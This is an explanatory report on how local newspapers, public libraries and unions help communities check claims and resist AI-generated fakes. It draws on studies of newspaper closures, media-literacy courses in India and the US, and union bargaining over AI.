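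Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, studied how losing a newspaper affects voting. They identified 110 newspapers, most of them weeklies, that closed or merged between 2009 and 2012, and matched the counties that lost them with statistically similar counties that had not lost one. They then compared how often voters in the two groups split their tickets in 2012, choosing one party's candidate for president and another's for the Senate. Split-ticket voters are presumably judging each candidate separately and not just going by party.

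Split-ticket voting was about 1.9% lower in the counties that had lost a paper. Darr and colleagues also compared counties whose papers closed in 2013 and 2014, after the election. They report in Scientific American that they found no difference in how those counties had voted in 2012. This suggests that counties about to lose a paper were not already more partisan. It can't rule out another change at the time of the closures, such as the failure of a big employer that deprived the paper of advertisers and also altered how people voted. The result also comes from a single election. Further analysis suggested that people in the counties that had lost a paper were no less informed about politics but relied more on party labels.

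Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found in *Financing dies in darkness?* that municipal borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a newspaper closed. They put the extra cost of a typical bond issue at $650,000, which equals 10 basis points a year on a $65 million bond repaid after ten years. They also found higher government wages and deficits, which they attribute to the loss of reporters who watched how officials spent money.

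Economic decline could both close a county's newspaper and raise its borrowing costs, so Gao and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they looked at neighbouring counties with similar economies whose papers survived, and found that these did not have the same rise in borrowing costs. Second, they used the spread of Craigslist, a free classified advertising website that opened in different cities at different times and took advertising from newspapers. Pacific Standard's *Uncovering the Financial Impacts of Local News Deserts* reports that papers within 30 miles of a city where Craigslist opened were 9.6% more likely to close. Borrowing costs also rose in these outlying places. Since Craigslist did not choose its cities based on their neighbours' finances, this makes it more likely that the closures caused the rise. The test would be misleading if Craigslist affected public finances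 in some other way, but it is hard to see how it would have done so on this scale.

Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs* (2018) reports that closures raise borrowing costs most in states with poor governance, and that online media had not made up for the loss of local papers. In 2026 Rebuild Local News used this research to estimate that the shortage of local news adds at least $1.1 billion a year to American communities' borrowing costs. That figure is much less certain than the original result, because Gao and colleagues measured what happened when particular papers closed, while the estimate extends their finding to a general shortage of reporters, including in places where the paper survives.

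Most newspapers shrink before they close, and many never close. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin studied this decline in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, which follows the spread of Craigslist across American counties between 1995 and 2009. They compared newspapers that had relied heavily on classified advertising with those that had relied on it less. After Craigslist arrived, the more dependent newspapers cut newsroom staff, especially those who covered politics, and printed less political news. They also lost readers, who did not compensate by getting more news elsewhere. Voters in the affected places became more likely to vote for one party across the ballot, much as Darr and colleagues found after closures. The design is strong because Craigslist's arrival hit some newspapers harder than others for reasons that had little to do with local politics.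 But the data end in 2009, before most people had smartphones, so a similar loss today might do either less damage or more.

These studies show that a newspaper affects how officials behave and how people vote, but none measures whether people believe fakes. It seems reasonable to expect that a paper's reporters would also help residents recognise a forged recording. Nobody has tested this by, for example, showing true and false local reports to people in similar counties with and without a paper, and comparing how well each group tells them apart.

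The closest evidence comes from *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, by Greene, Pisharody, Shapiro and colleagues, which used browsing data from millions of Microsoft Edge users. Surprisingly, it found little evidence that people in news deserts visit more low-quality sites, or that search engines and social media send them to such sites more often. People in news deserts did seem to read more national news.

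This is evidence against the idea that unreliable websites gain readers when a local paper closes. It is weaker evidence about local fakes, which often spread in ways that a record of website visits would miss. The data would not show that a resident heard a forged recording in a WhatsApp group, or saw a false report of a road closure on Facebook without clicking on anything. Greene and colleagues also did not measure what people believed. For now, the case that closures make towns more vulnerable to fakes rests mainly on what reporters did in incidents like Pikesville.

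### Trusted but not read

Americans trust local news more than national news. In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025, 70% of adults had at least some trust in information from local news organisations, compared with 56% for national ones. Both figures had fallen since 2016. The Courier-Herald's *Americans’ evolving relationship with local news, in charts* cites an earlier Pew survey in which 85% thought local news media were important to their community. But people were paying less attention to the news, and fewer than one in five Americans pay for news.

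The Medill Local News Initiative's *Medill Chicago News Survey 2025* (2025) found that 30% of people in the Chicago area get local news every day from content creators, such as people who post on social media, and only 18% get it daily from local newspapers. A newspaper that few residents read, even if most respect it, can't correct a rumour within an afternoon unless other people share its report.

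General trust in local news may also matter little in a particular dispute, as the reaction to The Banner's first report on Pikesville suggests. Surveys measure how people feel about local news on an ordinary day.

### An experiment with newspaper readers

AI-generated fakes could make a reliable newspaper more valuable. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, reasoned that if trustworthiness becomes scarce, people should be willing to pay more for it, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. But people who can't tell real from fake might instead stop believing any news source, including the reliable newspaper.

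*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large daily based in Munich. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers and some visitors to its website to take a quiz, and 17,199 people took it. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were made with AI. The others had to name the countries where real pictures were taken, so they also spent about four minutes on a quiz but did not learn how hard it is to spot a fake.

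People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the other group got 88% right. Taking the AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and slightly less trusting of the news, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The overall fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in a version that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell only from about 2.90 to 2.88 on a scale that ends at 3.

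But over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group. After five months, they were also just over one percentage point more likely to still subscribe, which cut the number who left by about a third. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

Their explanation is that readers want accurate information and compare sources. Suppose each source makes errors of a certain size, measured by their variance $\sigma$, and AI fakes add an amount $\Delta$ to the errors of an ordinary source. A newspaper that can catch some of the fakes suffers only a fraction $\alpha$ of this. In a simplified version of the model, the paper's advantage over the other source is then:

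$$(\sigma_{\text{other}} + \Delta) - (\sigma_{\text{paper}} + \alpha\Delta) = (\sigma_{\text{other}} - \sigma_{\text{paper}}) + (1-\alpha)\Delta$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the paper's errors start at 4 and a Facebook group's at 9, and that fakes add 6 to the group's. If the paper catches most fakes, so that $\alpha$ is 0.2, its errors rise to 5.2 and the group's to 15. Readers are right to trust both less, but the paper's advantage has nearly doubled, from 5 to 9.8.

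The results are encouraging, but some of the evidence is weak. The subscription figures come from about 6,000 people the researchers could follow, and after five months the groups differed by fewer than 40 subscribers. By the second week, the increase in visits was too small to distinguish from chance. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no difference in concern about misinformation, so it is unclear why the effect on subscriptions should last for months.

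The experiment also provides little evidence about people who don't already read the paper, because about 94% of those who took the quiz were subscribers. The rise in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers visited no more than before. The quiz also did not change how much people said they would pay for news.

Campante and colleagues have since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 subscribers to the same newspaper. They taught one group how to spot deepfake videos. This could have a different effect from showing people that they can't spot them, since readers who feel able to judge for themselves may think they need a newspaper less.

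### Would a small paper gain?

A weekly paper in southern Illinois is in a very different position from *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024 and helped break the Panama Papers story. If a weekly had 2,000 subscribers who each paid $60 a year, and all of them took the quiz with the same effect, it would keep about 24 people who would otherwise have left. Their subscriptions would bring in $1,440 a year, which is not enough to pay for a reporter.

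Under the model, a small paper might not get the same effect, because its advantage grows only if it catches fakes that other sources miss. In the example above, if the weekly has one overworked editor and $\alpha$ is 0.9, its errors rise from 4 to 9.4, and its advantage over the Facebook group grows only from 5 to 5.6. In an extension of the model, Campante and colleagues find that better outlets also invest more in protecting themselves from misinformation, so fakes may widen the gap between strong and weak newsrooms.

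When a fake concerns its own town, the weekly may be the only outlet that can check it in person, which gives it an advantage over a national paper. The check costs very little if the weekly has someone free to go. Readers might reward this work, but the experiment didn't test that because its pictures were not about the readers' own streets. A paper would also need to expose a few local fakes publicly before residents knew that it could.

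### When the newsroom publishes the fake

Newsrooms can also spread AI errors. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the nonexistent books to real authors, crediting Isabel Allende, for example, with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. A freelance writer for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, had used AI to compile the list and had not checked the result. Nobody in the *Sun-Times* newsroom reviewed it before it was printed. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed the same list.

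Mentioning a novel that doesn't exist does little harm, but the same process could let through a false evacuation route. Two newspapers in different cities made the same mistake because they had bought the same supplement, so a reader could not have caught it by comparing them. Papers buy such material because it costs less than employing people to write it, and the *Sun-Times* had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts a couple of months earlier. As newsrooms shrink, they have more reason to use AI and fewer people to check its output.

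Readers seem to dislike local news produced mostly by AI. In Medill's Chicago survey, from the spring of that year, 52% were uncomfortable with it, though 47% approved of AI in a supporting role. If a paper's value in an information disruption comes from its reporters having spoken to people, a story produced without reporting is worth little even when it is accurate.

A newspaper's publisher at least has to answer for its errors and can lose subscribers over them, whereas the people behind the fake storm alerts for American states have no subscribers. The *Sun-Times* withdrew the supplement from its digital edition, explained what had happened and said it would not charge subscribers for that issue.

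Local newsrooms can also catch each other's mistakes. In the summer of 2024, CJ Baker, a reporter at the *Powell Tribune* in Wyoming, noticed that quotations in the *Cody Enterprise*, a competing paper about half an hour's drive away, sounded slightly wrong. One of its stories, about the comedian chosen to lead a local parade, ended with a chatbot-like explanation of how journalists structure a news story. Baker called people the *Enterprise* had quoted, and they told him they had never spoken to its reporter. The reporter admitted using AI and resigned.

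## Libraries as places to learn, check and connect

Many towns that have lost their newspaper still have a public library. Its staff can teach people to judge claims before they encounter a fake, and help someone check a suspicious message when it arrives. In an emergency, the library may also be able to provide power and internet. Researchers have tested the teaching in one very large field experiment, but the evidence on how well libraries help people check claims or serve them in a disaster is mostly anecdotal.

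### Lessons in Bihar

False health claims are common in Bihar, India's poorest state, and children there hear them mostly from family and neighbours because few have their own phone. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a long course could help pupils judge such claims. The study included about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages.

Jeevika, a state government agency, let Amar and colleagues use 100 community libraries. They chose about six villages within three kilometres of each library and signed up pupils for a free course with a government certificate. After enrolment, they randomly assigned each village to lessons on either misinformation or conversational English, so pupils could not enrol because the subject appealed to them. The English lessons gave the comparison group a similar amount of time with a teacher and classmates.

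The misinformation course consisted of four 90-minute sessions after school over about 14 weeks, with homework in between. The first session covered what misinformation is and the harm it does, and the second covered biases in people's thinking and in the news. The third taught pupils to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to share. The fourth included role-play, in which one pupil played a parent repeating a false claim over dinner and another had to respond. All the examples were about health. Teachers encouraged pupils to notice emotional language and to ask who would know, such as the local health worker, but did not recommend particular news outlets.

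In the weeks after the last session, interviewers asked pupils to rate four true and four false health claims. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight in class. Amar and colleagues report intent-to-treat estimates, which measure the average effect of being offered the course, whether or not a pupil attended. Pupils attended about three of the four sessions on average, or roughly four and a half hours of teaching.

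The course raised discernment, the ability to believe true claims more than false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. Amar and colleagues estimate that this moved a typical pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the control group. Pupils' choices about what to share, their judgement of sources, and their views on vaccines and alternative medicine each improved by 0.21 standard deviations. Among the false claims, the course did most to reduce belief that cow urine cures COVID-19, and least to reduce belief that phone masts cause cancer.

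The course did less to change what pupils were willing to do. They could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help local government dispel false claims in a crisis. Overall, it had no significant effect on these choices, although it made boys more willing to act. Amar and colleagues think that girls faced stronger social pressure not to confront people or take a public role.

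About four months after the course, interviewers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and a parent or guardian of each. The pupils' advantage on health claims had shrunk only slightly, to 0.26 standard deviations. They were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories that had spread during India's 2024 general election, although the course had avoided politics. In the first survey, the course had made pupils slightly more doubtful of true claims as well as false ones, but this effect was no longer detectable.

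Parents of pupils who took the course were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health claims, with no robust gain on the other measures. Pupils had brought home summary sheets and assignments, which parents may have read or discussed. Surprisingly, this second-hand teaching worked as well as the lessons themselves. However, interviewers phoned parent and child in the same household, so some parents may have overheard or talked about the answers.

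### What the experiment leaves open

The course included advice about doctored images, but the surveys tested pupils on claims such as "exorcism treats snake bites", not on AI-made pictures, video or voices. The pupils were also teenagers. Their parents' results suggest that lessons can reach adults indirectly, but do not show that adults would attend four classes or learn as much as the pupils did.

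The experiment can't show whether the library setting mattered, because the English classes were held in the libraries too. Amar and colleagues chose the libraries partly because they were fairly new and had seats and blackboards, whereas many of Bihar's schools lack basic equipment. They suggest that a library was one of the few safe places for girls to go after school, which may be why girls attended more often than boys. But they credit the results largely to classroom teaching, and propose adding the course to school curricula.

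The teachers may also account for some of the effect. A media literacy organisation chose 50 of 400 applicants to teach the misinformation course, and those chosen included journalists and fact-checkers. A local consultant recruited the English teachers separately. If the misinformation teachers were better, a library that gave the same lesson plans to a busy member of staff might get weaker results.

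### One hour or six

Badrinathan's earlier study in India, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), tested a much shorter course, a single hour of in-person training, with 1,224 people during the 2019 elections. She taught two ways to verify information, corrected four false political stories and left a flyer with tips. Two weeks later, the people she trained were on average no better at identifying misinformation than people without the training.

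An hour of training seemed to achieve far more in the United States. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) studied 143 people, with an average age of 67, who took an online course called MediaWise for Seniors during the 2020 election. They judged 64% of headlines correctly before the course and 85% immediately afterwards. A comparison group that did not take the course went from 55% to 57%. Most of the improvement was on true headlines, where accuracy rose from 52% to 88%. Accuracy on false headlines rose from 75% to 82%.

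Australian researchers have since written a one-hour course for people over 55. University of Canberra's *60 minutes to media literacy* reports that participants' average media literacy scores rose by 23% and were still 11% above their starting level three months later. The New Daily's *The 60-minute course that could be key in combatting online misinformation* (2026) reports that there were 79 participants, some recruited through libraries.

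| Study | Teaching | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amar and colleagues | Four 90-minute classes for pupils | Randomly chosen villages with English lessons | Discernment up 0.32 standard deviations, and 0.26 after four months |
| Badrinathan | One hour in person | Randomly chosen people without the training | No detectable average effect after two weeks |
| Moore and Hancock | One hour online for older adults | People from a survey panel, not chosen at random | Large gain immediately afterwards |
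| University of Canberra | One hour for over-55s | Participants' own earlier scores | Up 23%, and 11% after three months |

The most obvious explanation for the difference between the two Indian studies is the amount of teaching. In Bihar, Amar and colleagues found no effects among pupils who attended only one session, and effects on most outcomes appeared only among those who attended at least three. But keen pupils attend more classes, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of extra sessions. The courses also differed in subject, as Badrinathan challenged political stories during an election, when people had reasons to defend their own side. The Bihar course started with health, and its effects did not vary with the party a pupil's family was likely to support. Its pupils also learned alongside classmates from a teacher they saw repeatedly, and the course carried the name of an agency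 that many of their parents trusted.

The amount of teaching cannot explain why one hour appeared to work in the United States and not in India. The Americans had chosen to take the course and were tested straight after it, whereas Badrinathan tested people two weeks later. Moore and Hancock tried to allow for motivation by comparing the course-takers with 80 people in the other group who said they would be interested in such a course, and got similar results. But saying yes to a survey question takes less commitment than finishing an hour of lessons. Moore, Tran and colleagues (2024) have since planned a randomised experiment on the same course with 1,600 people, which should give a more reliable answer.

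The Australian scores are harder to interpret because people may do better on a test the second time even if they learned nothing in between. When libraries piloted a version of the course, 97% of participating patrons said they would recommend it to a friend. That is a good sign for enrolment, but it doesn't show how much they learned.

A library that copied the Bihar course would need about six years to teach a town of 10,000 people. Classes of 25 would mean 400 groups with four sessions each, or 1,600 sessions at five a week. By the end, the first groups would probably need a refresher. Amar and colleagues put the full cost in India at $4.84 per pupil, or under $1 with existing teachers and no start-up costs, so the lessons need not be expensive where schools can provide them. Libraries may do better to concentrate on people whom schools don't reach.

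### Lessons about deepfakes

Many libraries already run classes on AI-made media. KCUR's *Mid-Continent Public Library is teaching people how to not be duped* (2026) describes workshops at a library system around Kansas City. Erin Kennedy, the system's digital innovation manager, wants people to treat video as they already treat text, knowing that "if something's in writing, it doesn't mean that it's true." She considers AI detection tools unreliable and recommends a method called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find other coverage, and trace the claim to where it first appeared. Outside organisations, including the writers' group PEN America, also use library rooms for such classes.

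This advice fits the evidence that people are bad at spotting fakes by eye. Poor video quality is also a problem for classes that rely on looking for flaws. In *Teaching library users about AI images*, a librarian's account of a workshop at a university library in Ohio, Hicks (2026) reports that low-resolution clips made it harder to tell real videos from AI-generated ones. The videos people forward to one another are often low quality too.

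No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a deepfake lesson in a public library, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments elsewhere. *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-generated images. Written and visual lessons helped people recognise fakes without making them distrust real pictures, but some of the benefit faded. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) found in an online experiment with Americans that specific tips improved detection.

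A library could use these lessons but would have to keep updating them. Guo and colleagues found that a course on GPT-5 faces worked well for that generator, while a general course hardly helped. Kennedy's advice to look for the source should last longer because it doesn't depend on how the latest fakes look.

### Checking a particular claim

Someone who has just received an alarming message needs an answer that day and can't wait for a course next month. A librarian could run a reverse image search on the photograph said to show a stabbing in Bradford, and might find that it really showed a car accident in Australia. A resident who got a registration deadline from a chatbot could ask a librarian to check it on the county's website.

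Library staff often feel unprepared for this work. The New Daily reports that 99% of library staff in Australia regard media literacy as essential work, but only 10% feel adequately equipped to support it. In the United States, the library training service WebJunction (2026) has published material for staff on helping people with misinformation one to one. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who take a doubtful claim to a librarian end up with more accurate beliefs than those who don't.

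Moore and Hancock's study suggests that people can learn to check claims for themselves. When asked to judge headlines, participants said they had looked up about 4% of them before the course and 71% after it. The comparison group hardly looked anything up in either survey. But all the headlines came from Snopes, a fact-checking site, so anyone who searched had a good chance of finding the answer.

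An online search is much less useful for checking a new local fake. When three teachers in Pikesville received the recording of their principal one evening, no fact-checker had written about it. A librarian could not have checked it online and would have had to ring the union, the school system or a reporter. Library staff therefore need contacts as well as search skills, and they should tell residents when they are only repeating what the newspaper has published.

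Librarians may also notice a rumour early. If five people ask about the same message in one morning, staff could alert the council or a reporter before it spreads further. This would cost very little, but someone at the library has to recognise the pattern and know whom to call.

### Working with journalists

Some libraries have brought in reporters to meet residents. In 2019 Brooklyn Public Library and THE CITY, a non-profit news site in New York, began holding public meetings called the Open Newsroom, where residents told journalists what they wanted to know about their neighbourhoods. When a rumour spreads, a small newsroom can struggle to hear about it in time and to get people to believe the correction. Meetings like these could help with both, because residents who have met a reporter at their branch have someone to ring and some reason to trust what she tells them.

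In the neighbouring borough of Queens, a journalist who covers misinformation in immigrant communities held workshops with the public library and an English-language programme for adults. RJI's *Worksheet* describes an exercise in which participants examined the videos in their own social media feeds. The journalist wanted to share what she had learned from her reporting and find out what information the residents lacked. Many of them spoke mainly Spanish, so a correction in an English-language paper might never have reached them. In Dallas, the library has invited people to meet staff of *The Dallas Morning News* and learn how the paper works.

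These projects seem sensible, but no one appears to have measured whether they make residents better at recognising false reports or more likely to call a reporter. Libraries could test this fairly simply by offering the meetings at half their branches, chosen at random, and later asking people near all the branches whom they would contact about a suspicious local story.

### Staying open in an emergency

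After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, people in New York and New Jersey charged their phones, looked for news and applied for aid online at libraries that still had electricity. In Ferguson, Missouri, schools closed during the unrest that followed the police killing of Michael Brown in 2014. The town's library stayed open and gave children somewhere to go, although its director, Scott Bonner, was its only full-time librarian. If he had fallen ill, the library might have had to close too.

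These cases show that a library can become an emergency centre, but they are successes, which attract more attention than branches that flooded or stayed locked. Aldrich's study of the Japanese tsunami is more systematic, but it grouped libraries with halls and parks and found only weak evidence that such places saved lives.

To help people during a disaster, a library needs its own generator or batteries in case the mains fail, and an internet connection that doesn't rely on local cables that may be damaged, such as a satellite link. Staff have to be able to get there, and some will have flooded homes or missing relatives. A branch that normally opens for 45 hours a week is closed for nearly three quarters of the time, so someone also needs the authority and money to open it outside those hours.

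During an emergency, rumours can spread through a crowded reading room as easily as facts. Someone should be in regular contact with the emergency managers and post their updates, with the time, where everyone can see them. Residents can then tell whether a report about a closed road is ten minutes or ten hours old. Unlike the radio broadcasts after Hurricane Helene, library staff could also take questions.

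### Money and opening hours

All this depends on staff, and American libraries have spent nearly two years unsure of their federal funding. On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the elimination of the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), which gives federal grants to libraries and museums. The administration cancelled grants and dismissed the IMLS board, according to Public Libraries Online, and Publishers Weekly reports that it put 85% of the agency's staff on paid leave. It also halted the agency's research, including the national survey of public libraries' opening hours and staff numbers.

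Twenty-one states sued. MBLC (2025), the Massachusetts library agency, reported that on 21 November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the order exceeded the president's authority. The judge permanently barred the administration from dismantling the IMLS. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in April 2026. A few days later it settled a separate lawsuit with the American Library Association (ALA). ALA (2026) says that under the settlement the IMLS has restored the cancelled grants and reversed the staff cuts.

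Democracy Forward's *ALA v Sonderling Settlement Agreement* (2026) does not guarantee future money, because it ties the agency's grants to whatever Congress provides. The administration has proposed cutting the agency's budget to almost nothing next year. Nomer's *Kansas librarians tell their story* (2026) reports that the agency's grants supply about 30% of the Kansas State Library's budget. In September the agency invited applications for 2027 grants, with a deadline of 13 November. A House of Representatives committee has approved a bill that would maintain the agency's funding. But American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026) notes that neither the full House nor the Senate has passed it, and current government funding runs out on 11 December 2026. The same article reports that the administration also opposes the subsidies that help libraries pay for broadband.

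Local taxes matter more to whether a branch can open. Voters approved 41 of the 60 local library funding measures on ballots in November, according to Huizenga (2026) in *The November 2026 Stacks*, a newsletter from the campaign group EveryLibrary. They also rejected both measures that would have defunded or closed a library. Florida voters, however, approved a tax change that will take hundreds of millions of dollars from city and county budgets. All seven libraries in Manatee County could face shorter hours, fewer staff or closure. Cuts like these would hurt most in a recession, when more people come in to look for work.

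### Trust and disputes over books

Americans have generally trusted libraries. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2017, 78% of adults said that public libraries helped them find trustworthy and reliable information. The survey predates many of the current disputes over which books libraries should hold, so it may overstate trust today, at least where those disputes have been bitter.

Some of these disputes now threaten libraries' budgets or the people who run them. Huizenga writes that campaigners in Saline County, Arkansas, tried to cut the library's funding after failing to get books removed, but voters refused. Arkansas's State Library Board has been working on rules that would let it withhold money from libraries that don't restrict what children can read. After objections, it revised the rules again in November and reopened them for public comment. Albanese (2026) reports in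 *The Queue* that a judge in Wyoming has allowed a defamation case by the librarian Terri Lesley to go ahead. Her library's board dismissed her in 2023 after a long argument over books for young people.

A director defending her job has less time to plan for emergencies or build contacts with reporters. Staff may also hesitate to help with the claims that most need checking. If a recording appears to show a school board candidate insulting parents, one side will probably resent whatever the librarian finds. Librarians can reduce this risk by showing people the evidence and letting them judge it, as the Bihar teachers did when they declined to recommend particular outlets. But many people dismissed the union in Pikesville as partisan even though it was right about the principal, and a library that half the town already regards as political could get the same reaction.

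## Unions as a channel for information and bargaining

Unlike a library, which serves anyone and tries to stay neutral, a union openly takes its members' side and knows who they are and where they work. If hospital staff read in a forged memo that software would replace all the medical secretaries by Friday, the union branch could text every secretary it represents within the hour and also demand an answer from management.

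### What a union has

A union has a list of its members with their phone numbers, which few other local groups have. It also holds regular meetings and has elected representatives in the workplace, called shop stewards in the United States, who usually do the same job as the people they represent. Members' dues pay for staff and lawyers, so this funding doesn't depend on advertisers or a council's budget. Most unusually, a union has a legal right to bargain. In the United States, once a majority of a group of workers choose a union, their employer has to negotiate with it over pay and conditions. The employer also generally has to give the union the information it needs to negotiate, whereas the hospital doesn't have to answer a reporter who asks about the memo.

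Frymer and Grumbach, in *Labor Unions and White Racial Politics*, describe how union branches share information with each other and with state and national offices, and how stewards pass it on to their colleagues. A steward with a copy of the memo could therefore find out whether other hospitals have received the same one.

Many unions use this structure less than they could. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan, 2025) surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025. Just under 80% said their branch sent them information about government at least once a year, but only about 13% received it every week or two. Among members of the service workers' union SEIU, 15% said they never heard from their branch about state or local government, compared with 49% in the food and retail union UFCW, although only 56 UFCW members took part.

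When Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked union members which source they trusted most for information about the economy, 11.8% chose their union. More chose television or radio (22%), newspapers (17%) and social media or podcasts (17%). A hospital secretary who prefers television for news about inflation may still believe her union steward about a memo at work.

### Whether unions change members' minds

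Union members often agree with their union, which may be because the union influenced them or because they joined a union they already agreed with. Kim and Margalit (2017), in *Unions don't just channel the political preferences of their workers*, tried to separate the two explanations by surveying more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries about trade policy. They used each union's lobbying and public statements on trade bills to score how protectionist it was. Members of more protectionist unions heard more from their union about trade and were better at describing its position. Members' own views also tended to match their union's, while the views of non-members in the same industry did not.

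Some American states have "right-to-work" laws, under which unions can't make workers pay dues as a condition of keeping a job. Membership there depends more on personal choice, so if people were joining unions they already agreed with, the match between members' views and their union's should have been closer, but Kim and Margalit found no systematic difference.

They also studied what happened when the United Auto Workers changed its position on a trade agreement with South Korea. The union had long opposed the agreement, saying it threatened tens of thousands of American jobs, but endorsed it after negotiators changed the terms. Before the endorsement, union members in the car industry were more protectionist than non-members. Afterwards, members' support for trade restrictions fell significantly, while non-members' support did not. Members may have been responding to the better terms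 rather than the endorsement, but they probably heard about those terms from the union, since non-members in the same industry had the same reason to welcome them. In the journal version, *Informed Preferences?* (2017), Kim and Margalit estimate that people's choice of whether to join explains at most a quarter of the difference between members and non-members.

Frymer and Grumbach studied white workers' attitudes to Black Americans, using two surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2010 and 2016. They measured "racial resentment" by whether people agreed with statements like the claim that Black Americans should work their way up "without any special favors". White workers who joined a union became less resentful than those who did not, by 4% to 5.5% of the scale's length. Those who left a union showed almost no change. Frymer and Grumbach argue that leaders of racially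 mixed unions need workers of all races to vote together, and so have a practical reason to discourage resentment.

A much larger study casts doubt on effects of this kind. *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan, 2025) combined 14 surveys that followed a total of 49,638 people between 1956 and 2022. Yan compared changes among people who joined a union with changes among those who did not, found that joining had no substantive effect on their politics, and could often rule out even a modest one. An earlier version, *The minimal effects of union membership on political attitudes* (Yan, 2023), covered 59 political, economic and racial attitudes and reached the same conclusion. Yan suggests that members may not receive the union's messages, may ignore them, or may care more about other things.

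European studies also find that much of the agreement exists before people join. *The wind of no change* (2024) finds that unions in Germany and Britain mainly attract people who already share their politics, and then move them slightly to the left. Hadziabdic and Baccaro, in *A Switch or a Process?*, followed Swiss and British workers and found that attitudes start to shift well before people join. Comparing people just before and just after they join could therefore miss part of the change.

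Yan's results are consistent with the case of the car workers, who were already members when their union changed its position on an issue that directly concerned their jobs. Unions can probably influence members on questions about their own work, if they take a clear position and talk about it, but have little effect on members' politics in general. A warning about a forged hospital memo would be the sort of message that members notice.

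### Influence is not accuracy

These studies measured whether members came to agree with their union, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. The car workers might have followed the union just as readily if its assessment of the trade agreement had been wrong. They knew their union's position, but that doesn't show they knew more about trade. Frymer and Grumbach cite other research suggesting that union membership increases political knowledge, which is better evidence that unions inform people.

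Inflation shows how hard it can be to tell whether unions are informing their members or persuading them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked workers to pick the main cause of inflation, and 48.5% of union members chose corporate greed, compared with 40.5% of non-members. Non-members were more likely to blame the government. The researchers think unions missed an opportunity by not explaining inflation to more of their members. But the survey allowed only one answer to a question with several reasonable ones, so if more members had chosen corporate greed, it would show that unions had persuaded them, not that they understood inflation better.

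A union has interests of its own, which is why many people in Pikesville discounted what the principals' union said. A union has more reason to check an employer's claim that layoffs are unavoidable than to check a damaging rumour about the same employer during a strike. The beliefs a union encourages among its members can also change. Many American unions once discriminated against Black workers, and in 1882 they campaigned for the law that barred Chinese labourers from entering the country.

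The hospital branch can show people its evidence, as a librarian can in a local dispute. If its text about the memo names the manager who denied writing it and gives the time of the call, even a secretary who dislikes the union can check the claim.

### What unions win when AI arrives

*WHAT WE'RE READING*, by Phillips, reposts a *Northwest Labor Press* account of a union's response to AI at the *News Tribune* in Tacoma, Washington. Kristine Sherred, a reporter there, noticed that a colleague's story had reappeared in clumsier prose and without his name on it. She sent the link to fellow union members, and they eventually found out that their employer, McClatchy, had put the story through an AI tool that rewrites articles for different audiences. The staff used the same network to decide how to respond, and the union made AI policy central to its contract campaign.

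Unions can bargain for a clause requiring the employer to tell them before it introduces an AI system, which also gives members a reliable account to compare with rumours. They can also bargain for a say for staff in how the employer uses the system, limits on that use, and retraining at the employer's expense. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) reports that American unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. The institute supports unions and produced the brief with the research arm of the country's main union federation.

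One of the largest agreements covers 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff at Kaiser Permanente. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes the 2025 agreement as the first by a major American healthcare employer to give workers a say at every stage of decisions about AI, from choosing which problems it should address to training people to use it. A small senior group sets the overall strategy, and thousands of front-line teams identify problems that AI could help with. Researchers who studied the negotiations found that staff were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them. Such reassurance is useful only if the representatives know enough about the software to be right.

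Other contracts protect jobs more directly. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026), bars the university from laying off staff the union represents "as a direct result" of using generative AI. In Washington, DC, seven bookshop employees approved a contract that allows AI to assist them but not replace them. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports that the national union's bargaining staff supplied the wording. This helped the booksellers a great deal, since seven people could hardly have afforded a lawyer who specialises in AI.

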